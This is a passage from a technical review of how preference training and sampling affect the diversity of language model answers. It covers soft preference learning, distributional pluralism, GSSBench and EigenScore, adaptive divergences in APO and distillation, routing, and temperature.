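The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic HH with β = 0.1 and w between 1 and 11, then sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at higher sampling temperatures, using three measures of diversity and three of quality. Soft Preference Learning had the better trade-off between diversity and quality in all nine combinations of these measures, and in six of the nine when DPO used more refined sampling methods, such as min-p.

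They also tested political variety by generating 32 replies to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test. GPT-4o mini rated each reply from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Ratings varied more with w = 2 than under DPO, and about as much as under DPO at temperature 1.4, a setting that often produced gibberish. But the test measured only how much a model's replies differed from each other, so a model could score well by agreeing half the time with a statement that 95% of people reject.

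On school mathematics problems, which have one answer, giving entropy more weight (w = 1.1) raised the success rate over 128 attempts from 48.8% to 58.3% for hard problems but lowered it from 85.3% to 81.1% for medium ones.

A weight between ordinary DPO and full proportionality worked best, possibly because annotators sometimes disagree by mistake. The paper cites a 37% disagreement rate in Anthropic HH, much of which may be random noise. If so, favoring the majority cancels individual errors. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 37% disagreement rate between annotators, but as evidence of diverse preferences. The choice of objective depends on which interpretation is right, and this can't be determined from the vote counts alone.

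### Training on distributions of opinion

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they record what people answered. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained models on opinion data from the United States and Pakistan. For Pythia-2.8B, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from American opinion was 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.35 after DPO and 0.07 after a method designed to match the group's distribution of beliefs. The three methods ranked in the same order for Pakistan. Supervised fine-tuning is mass-covering, so its lower divergence than DPO's supports using a mass-covering objective to represent differing views.

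Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used forward KL to fine-tune Llama-3.2 1B on the full distribution of answers to each question in part of OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 American survey questions. On unseen questions, the average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the answer scale to match the human distribution, was 0.13. It was 0.22 for the original model across the dataset, and 0.17 with the best single temperature. Changing the temperature cannot correct a model's error about which answer is most popular, because it doesn't change how the model ranks the answers.

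Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo also trained the model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, for which 100 people each name something, such as a thing people read. The total variation distance between the model's answers and theirs fell by only 0.07, to 0.67, and the model became somewhat worse at creative writing.

*Sample What You Say* uses GRPO to match a target distribution. Each answer's reward is twice the result of subtracting its share among the other samples in the group from its target share. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, and 95% of the other samples are A, an A earns −0.5 and a B earns 0.5. On average, this reduces the squared differences between the policy's probabilities and the target's, so the method fits the target without using either direction of KL divergence.

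Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on prompts that stated either the colors in an urn or a country's answers to a survey question. On new prompts of both kinds, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what a perfect random sampler would show. When the model had to infer the probabilities from details such as the respondent's country, training removed 56% to 69% of this excess error. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.1 points.

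In a separate test on mathematical distributions, such as biased coins, training with forward KL fitted the training examples better than training with the new reward. But forward KL lowered the model's MMLU score by 10 points and its score on an instruction-following test by 23, while the reward changed both by less than 2. So mass-covering training can match a distribution well and still damage other abilities.

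### Whether a model can still express the other view

A model can favor one view by default and still express another on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether one-sided training preserves this ability. They used questions about everyday decisions, covering six dimensions of cultural values. Each question had two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. For each dimension, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each side.

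With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side as training continued. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty made them worse at a fixed number of training steps.

The supervised fine-tuning result is further evidence that a mass-covering loss preserves only the views in its data. Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. Training it only to recognize the matching answer restored much of its steerability and left its default view mostly unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to preserve steerable pluralism without broadening the default distribution.

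### Objections to copying opinion frequencies

A model that matches a population repeats its errors and prejudices in proportion. If 20% of people believe a false claim about vaccines, the model would make that claim in one reply out of five. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers before matching frequencies. Their distinction between correct and reasonable answers excludes the vaccine claim, because the evidence settles the question. It helps less with prejudice, because a harmful view can have wide support. Their definition allows extra restrictions, such as safety rules, but someone has to choose them.

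Choosing the population is also a value judgment. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, a local community, experts and marginalized groups as possible choices. It adds that inequality affects how common each opinion is, and that opinions change over time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends that developers state whose judgments define success. Doing so opens the choice to criticism, but developers still have to make it.

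Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer set a target for how often each view should appear, separately from the reward. Training then maximizes the reward while keeping the model's mix of views near the target. The target can differ from public opinion, for instance by giving a small minority more space. Because the target applies to views rather than individual wordings, it also avoids favoring a view that can be worded in more ways.

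For many questions, no survey exists. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates a population's opinions from its demographic composition without training on any observed opinions. Such an estimate could serve as the target, but it would add its own errors.

Even a model that perfectly matches the distribution of views in a population, a property called distributional pluralism, may not help an individual user. If the model gives view A to 70% of the people who ask and view B to the rest, each person sees one view and may not learn that others disagree. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys and studies of culture, where someone looks at many samples together. For a person who wants advice, an answer that sets out the main positions is usually better.

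Another problem with a forward KL penalty is that it preserves the reference model's spread of views, which may not match any population's. Pretraining on internet text might give a model the views of people who write online, who are not a representative sample of the public. Sorensen and colleagues found a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.26 between Japanese and American survey answers, and all five pretrained models in their comparison were further than that from the American answers. Staying close to such a model may prevent some of the damage from post-training, but matching a population requires data about that population.

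## Estimating how many answers a prompt allows and adjusting training to it

To apply the matching proposal, a developer must estimate how many acceptable answers each prompt allows and broaden or narrow training to match. Estimates based on the variety of a model's own outputs are rough, although strong models can sort prompts into kinds of task fairly well. A deeper problem is that the number of acceptable answers is often the wrong thing to estimate, because even when only one answer is right, the best amount of variety depends on how uncertain the model is and how many answers the user can check. Most methods that adjust variety case by case use signals other than the number of answers, and instructions given at use time can provide some of the same control with less effort.

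### What counts as another answer

Most questions that people ask chatbots seem to allow several answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 500 questions from WildChat and found that 288 had more than one valid answer but a limited number, while 89 had infinitely many. Under a rule that only separates "one" from "many", about three-quarters of these questions would therefore get a mass-covering objective, whether they allow three answers or infinitely many.

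Why a question has several answers also matters. *MAPLE* (2026), a benchmark of factual knowledge, uses a language model to filter out questions with more than one valid answer, and the model's instructions list three reasons a question might have several. A fact can have several values at once, like a country's neighbors. It can change over time, like the location of a company's headquarters. Or it can depend on context, such as the classification system used.

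These cases call for different behavior. Any neighboring country is a correct reply, but a company's old address is usually wrong now, and a mass-covering objective might keep it among the model's answers. When the answer depends on context, a clarifying question may be better than any single answer. People also disagree about how many answers a prompt allows, as Jiang and colleagues found with their raters.

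### Ranking prompts with GSSBench

Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Space Size*, avoid counting by comparing prompts. "Write an email to Dan" allows fewer answers than "Write an email", because every reply to the narrower request also satisfies the broader one. Their benchmark, GSSBench, has 9,300 pairs of prompts in which one prompt should clearly allow more answers. They built the pairs in six ways:

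| Construction | Fewer answers | More answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | A poem about the moon | Anything except a poem about the moon |
| Factual question | The fastest land animal | Any land animal |
| Random choice | One of two listed colors | One of six listed colors |
| Subset | A Python program that turns CSV files into JSON | Any Python program |
| Union | A song idea | An idea for a song, poem, movie or book |
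| Intersection | A poem of up to eight lines in rhyming couplets | Any poem |

Prompt length doesn't give the answer away, because the longer prompt allows more answers in some constructions and fewer in others.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and computed eight measures of variety or uncertainty. A measure gets a pair of prompts right if it gives a higher score to the one that allows more answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best measures were two versions of EigenScore, which turns each answer into a vector and uses the logarithm of a determinant to calculate how widely the vectors spread. If we leave out a centering step, the determinant for two unit vectors with cosine similarity c is 1 − c², which is 0.02 for two nearly identical answers (c = 0.99) and 0.75 for two less similar ones (c = 0.5).

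The table shows accuracy for five of the eight measures, with a margin of error of about two points. The "internal" version of EigenScore takes its vectors from the model's own layers, and the "external" version from a separate embedding model. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures the uncertainty across groups.

| | Perplexity | Overlap between answers | Semantic entropy | EigenScore, internal | EigenScore, external |
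|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B-Instruct | 60.0% | 66.5% | 54.6% | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.5% | 60.8% | 49.7% | 63.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.8% | 61.5% | 57.8% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.1% | 55.5% | 51.2% | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.7% | 51.8% | 48.0% | 61.3% | 58.6% |

Even the best combination gets a quarter of the pairs wrong. The prompts in each pair are also closely related, so GSSBench doesn't test comparisons between very different prompts, such as an arithmetic problem and a request for a poem. A training scheme would have to make those comparisons, though they may be easier.

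A low score can mean that the measure is poor or that the model's answers vary too little. Yu and colleagues assume that a model's range of answers is close enough to the correct range for the comparison to be informative. This assumption is weakest for models whose outputs have collapsed. Qwen3-8B scored lower than the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B on seven of the eight measures, possibly because its answers vary less with the prompt.

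This makes EigenScore risky as a guide to training. If a model answers every request for a joke with the same joke, its EigenScore will be low. A developer who used the score to count acceptable answers would choose a mode-seeking objective for jokes, which could make the collapse worse.

EigenScore can also make a hard question with one answer look open-ended, because a model that doesn't know a fact tends to give several different answers. For this reason, researchers first used the score to detect hallucinations. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong answer has exactly the right amount of variety for a factual question, so the score doesn't reveal the error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

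They also tested whether the measures could identify ambiguous prompts that call for clarification. The external EigenScore was higher on average for ambiguous prompts with all five models. The difference was statistically significant but too small to guide decisions about single prompts. When they used the score to classify individual prompts with Llama-8B-Instruct, it was right only 56% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o.

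EigenScore did somewhat better at detecting a choice of method. The test used two versions of 1,000 logic questions, one that required a particular solution method and one that offered a choice of five. The external EigenScore ranked the two versions correctly 65% to 73% of the time with three Qwen3 reasoning models. The test measures variety in written solutions, not in final answers.

### EigenScore in preference training

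Yu and colleagues also used EigenScore to choose training examples for DivPO, the method that trains a model toward unusual answers among the good ones. They scored each answer by how much the sample's EigenScore fell when they left that answer out, a measure they call LOOE. In the other versions of DivPO in the table below, an answer counts as unusual if it has low probability or is far from the average answer.

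| | Reward | Lexical diversity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline, temperature 1 | 0.114 | 0.184 | −2.43 |
| Untrained baseline, temperature 2 | 0.108 | 0.254 | −2.32 |
| Untrained baseline, temperature 3 | 0.084 | 0.349 | −2.17 |
| DPO | 0.126 | 0.184 | −2.48 |
| DivPO, low probability | 0.124 | 0.226 | −2.38 |
| DivPO, distance from average | 0.119 | 0.286 | −2.42 |
| DivPO, LOOE | 0.114 | 0.320 | −2.34 |

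LOOE produced the trained model with the most varied answers on both measures, but its reward was no higher than the baseline's. The low-probability version kept nearly all of DPO's gain in reward but added less variety than LOOE. The versions used different thresholds for what counts as a good answer, so the differences may not come from the diversity measures alone.

Yu and colleagues selected the training prompts in advance, and all of them asked for creative work. They therefore used LOOE to choose which answers to prefer, but not to decide how much variety each prompt should have. They leave for future work training that widens or narrows a model's range of answers by task.

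### Classifying the task instead

Jain and colleagues use their eight kinds of task to control variety without counting answers. They have the model classify the prompt, then give it an instruction for that kind of task. For a mathematics problem, they tell the model that there is one correct answer and ask for different solution strategies. For creative writing, they ask for changes in elements such as tone, genre and point of view. For a factual question with one answer, they allow small changes in wording but require the answer to stay the same.

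They compared this method with a general request for different responses and with ordinary sampling at three temperatures, using five models and 344 prompts. Each method produced five responses per prompt. On questions with one correct answer, the general request and high temperatures produced about two different answers on average, while GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave one with the task-specific instructions. On mathematics problems, the general request did not produce varied strategies, while the specific instructions produced two or three. The specific instructions also gave more variety on open-ended tasks, but made no significant difference when a prompt had several checkable answers, probably because the meaning of "different" is already clear there.

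The apparent conflict between variety and quality depended heavily on how each was measured. More variety came with much lower quality when Jain and colleagues measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model. They then used judges that looked for the relevant kind of difference and graded quality with a checklist for each prompt. Under these measures, GPT-4o lost a negligible amount of quality, and the other models lost a small amount, though the loss was more noticeable for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

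Some of this improvement may come from how it was measured. The instructions specified the same kind of difference that the judges checked for, and the three commercial models served as both writers and judges. The checklist scores also ranged only from 1 to 5, so they could fail to show a modest decline. Accuracy on the factual and mathematical questions, which is less open to these objections, often stayed the same or improved.

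Labeling a prompt by its kind of task also seems easier than labeling it by how many answers it allows. Two of the paper's authors independently classified the 200 prompts whose category didn't follow from their source, and disagreed on only 11. But they had helped design the categories, so other people might agree less often.

A developer could use the same categories in training. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced the diversity signal in DARLING, the method that multiplies quality by variety, with judges that took the kind of task into account. This further increased the relevant kind of variety and let training suppress variety where a prompt had one answer. They changed the reward, not the divergence, so the results support adjusting training to the task but don't show that the divergence should change.

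### One correct answer and more than one draw

In the calibration example, exactly one of two answers is correct. Given the information available to the model, A is correct with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Suppose the user can recognize the correct answer, for instance by running a test.

| | Success with one draw | Success with two draws |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 60% | 60% |
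| Answer A 60% of the time and B 40% | 52% | 76% |

With two draws, the mixed policy fails only if both miss. The probability of this is 0.4² = 0.16 if A is correct and 0.6² = 0.36 if B is correct, so the overall chance of failure is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 24%.

No other mixture does better with two independent draws. With k draws, the best odds of A to B are 1.5 raised to the power 1/(k − 1), so with ten draws the best policy gives A only 51% of the time. As the number of draws increases from one to ten, the best policy goes from complete concentration to an almost even split, even though the question always has one correct answer.

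Uncertainty matters as much as the number of draws. If A is correct with probability p, drawing twice from the proportional policy raises the chance of producing the correct answer by (1 − p)² compared with always answering A. The gain is 16 percentage points when p is 0.6 but 0.01 points when p is 0.99. A developer who knew only that the question had one correct answer could not distinguish these cases.

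*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a training objective on similar reasoning. It treats variety as a rational response to uncertainty about the reward, and evaluates sets of actions under a range of possible reward functions. In the example, one reward function rewards A and another rewards B. A is the best single action, but the best set of two contains both and succeeds under either function. The same reasoning applies to a joke when the user's taste is unknown, so reward uncertainty covers both factual and creative tasks, which counting answers does not.

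Experiments on temperature also suggest that the number of draws matters. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, which was zero for some questions and above zero for others.

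The best temperature differed between questions but depended more on the number of draws than on each question's difficulty. For at least some numbers of draws, an ideal mixture of temperatures solved about 10% more questions than any one fixed temperature. Choosing a single temperature to suit the number of draws recovered much of that advantage. Orly and colleagues did not test whether the number of correct answers affects the best temperature. But their result suggests a developer can gain a lot by asking how many samples a user will check, without estimating anything about individual questions.

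### Changing the divergence during training

Wang (2025), in *APO*, changes α as training proceeds. For each prompt, APO samples eight answers and builds a target that gives more probability to those with higher rewards. It then fits the policy to this target with an α-divergence. In the convention used here, the schedule is

α = 0.1 + 0.55 c g,

where c measures the policy's confidence and g measures recent improvement in reward. Confidence is zero when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the eight answers and one when it puts everything on a single answer. Improvement is zero whenever the average reward is no higher than its recent level.

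Training therefore starts close to forward KL and becomes more mode-seeking only if the policy is both confident and improving. If c and g are both 0.5, α is about 0.24. If the policy is very confident but its reward has stopped rising, α is again 0.1, which is meant to keep the policy from settling early on a bad answer. Wang reports that α values above about 0.7 consistently caused entropy to collapse without clearly increasing reward.

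In the published algorithm, the schedule never moves α from 0.1. Before making an update, the algorithm compares each answer's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that generated it. The two policies are identical at that point, so the eight answers get equal weight and c is zero. The software may work differently, for instance by making several updates per batch.

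Wang compared three versions of APO with two related algorithms by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems of medium difficulty. One version used this schedule, one kept α fixed at 0.4, and one adjusted α so that about half the sampled answers contributed to each update. All five runs ended with an average training reward of about 0.6 to 0.7. The choice of divergence made little difference to reward, and the reported results don't include a measure of variety. APO also uses a single α for each training step, so an arithmetic problem and a request for a poem in the same batch would be trained with the same α.

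Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, change the divergence at individual tokens. A small student model writes solutions and a larger teacher evaluates each token, normally through reverse KL. They add a forward KL term wherever the entropy of the teacher's next-token distribution exceeds 0.8. This term covers only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, so the student doesn't have to imitate unlikely ones.

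With ordinary reverse KL distillation, 6.8% of a student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's. The new method kept more of the teacher's uncertainty. Its average pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than that of baseline distillation methods by 1.4 points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points for one with 4 billion. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points.

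This resembles the matching proposal in form, because the objective becomes more mass-covering where the teacher gives several continuations substantial probability. But each of these problems has one correct final answer, so a rule based on the number of correct final answers would have used reverse KL everywhere and missed the gain. The entropy threshold also imperfectly detects a choice between methods. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so an even choice between two continuations would not trigger the forward term.

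*PIVOT* (2026), another distillation method, suggests choosing between forward and reverse KL by the student's initial accuracy. On a hard set of mathematics problems, where the student initially got 5% right, reverse KL beat forward KL by 0.57 points. Forward KL did modestly better where initial accuracy was higher. Such small differences are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are consistent with DPH-RL, which applies its mass-covering loss only to prompts the model has already mastered.

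### Changing β or entropy for each example

Other methods keep the same divergence and vary its strength. *SP^2DPO* (2026) gives each preference pair its own β, based on the meaning of the preference and how reliable it seems. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which trains a safety filter for Chinese text, raises β for pairs that the model already separates well and lowers it for harder ones. A developer could adjust β by pair to protect minority preferences, but neither method estimates how many answers a prompt allows.

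Setting β for each pair can also make the training targets inconsistent. Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. If β is 0.1 for both comparisons, DPO's target gap in log probability relative to the reference model is 10 between A and B and 10 between B and C, which implies a gap of 20 between A and C. But if β is 0.2 for the pair A and C, the target gap for that pair is only 10. Using one β for all pairs from the same prompt would avoid this conflict.

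*Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) adjusts a bonus for randomness for each question. The bonus applies only when the model's current accuracy on the question is at or below a chosen level, and it grows as accuracy falls. This encourages the model to try more approaches when its current ones fail. The bonus can change as the model's accuracy changes during training, even though the number of correct answers stays the same.

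This rule seems to conflict with *PIVOT*, which favors the more mode-seeking direction on hard tasks, possibly because *PIVOT* has a teacher to supply good solutions, while a model learning from its own attempts has to find them. If so, the right amount of randomness for a hard question depends on where the training examples come from.

### Sending each prompt to a different model

A provider with several models can choose the one likely to give the best range of answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested this with 18 open models, asking each for 50 answers to a prompt. Their score, diversity coverage, is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible. If 20 of the 50 answers are distinct and each has half the maximum quality, the score is 20%.

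They then trained a small classifier, or router, to predict the best model for each prompt. Most of its training data came from 700 WildChat prompts. The second column below shows results on similar prompts, and the third on a separate collection of open-ended questions.

| | WildChat prompts | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on the training prompts | 23.8% | 38.6% |
| Router with the best WildChat score | 26.3% | 39.3% |
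| Router with the best score on separate questions | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| Perfect choice for each prompt | 33.0% | 59.6% |

On WildChat, the best router achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Its improvement on the separate questions was not statistically significant, and even the best router on those questions achieved only about a tenth. The WildChat improvement came from better answers, as the router produced fewer distinct ones than the best single model (38.1 against 42.6).

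Different models did best on different prompts, even though all these prompts allow many answers, so a developer who knew only that a prompt was open-ended would still not know which model to use. On simpler questions with a fixed list of correct answers, the choice of model hardly mattered. The best single model scored 96.9%, and choosing the best model for each question would have raised the score to 97.9%.

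### Instructions and temperature

Changing a prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tested five additional ways of phrasing requests on 12 topics with 15 models, and these reliably increased measured variety. A provider can add instructions or reword requests automatically, so users don't have to write these prompts. The experiment didn't settle whether quality suffered.

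Whether it is better to ask a model for variety or train it further may depend on the model. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared the two approaches on tasks such as writing mathematics problems for students. Asking for variety reduced overlap in wording by 34% and similarity in meaning by 28% for two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For smaller open models, training improved these measures more than prompting did. But after DPO, only 76% of the mathematics problems written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were solvable. Among acceptable outputs, training did little to change the mix of instructional forms, so part of the measured gain may have had little value for teachers.

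Temperature is easier to adjust than training or instructions but less selective, because raising it also adds randomness in the middle of a calculation. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 nearly doubled lexical diversity but lowered the reward from 0.114 to 0.084. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes methods that learn sampling settings for each prompt, which would allow more selective control.

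A comparison of training objectives should also sample from each model at its best temperature. Zucchet and Linderman found that distillation with forward KL reduced a student's accuracy on mathematics, while reverse KL slightly improved it. They suggest that much of this gap may come from sampling at a temperature of 1, because a model with higher entropy is more likely to sample a wrong token somewhere in a long solution. Lowering the temperature might recover some of the lost accuracy without retraining.

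### The cost of a wrong estimate

In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the broad policy's success rate is 8 percentage points lower than the narrow policy's for users who draw once and 16 points higher for users who draw twice. If these are the only two kinds of user, the broad policy has the higher average success rate when more than a third of users draw twice. The better choice therefore depends on how people use the model, even if the developer has counted the answers correctly.

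Mistakes about the kind of task can do more harm. If a system treats a factual question with one answer as a question with many, it may ask the model for five different correct answers, and at least four of the five must be wrong. If it treats a request for a riddle as having only one answer, it may give the user the same riddle five times, which is repetitive but introduces no false claims. Confusing a request for advice with a design problem may do little harm, since both call for several approaches.

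In Jain and colleagues' tests, the three commercial models chose the right category for 82% to 86% of prompts, compared with 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 46% for Mistral-7B. The researchers suggest these errors help explain why the smaller models lost more quality when they gave varied answers. Newer models may classify prompts more accurately. A provider could use a strong model to classify prompts for a weaker one, or leave the default behavior unchanged when the category is unclear.

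The effect of a wrong label in training depends on what the label controls. In the earlier example with two correct answers, a forward KL penalty left more probability on wrong answers than a reverse penalty with the same β, and balanced the correct answers no better. Wrongly labeling such a problem as open-ended would therefore only make the model less accurate. A wrong label at use time affects one reply, and the user can rephrase the request, but a wrong label in training can change how the model answers similar prompts later, and rephrasing may not undo that.
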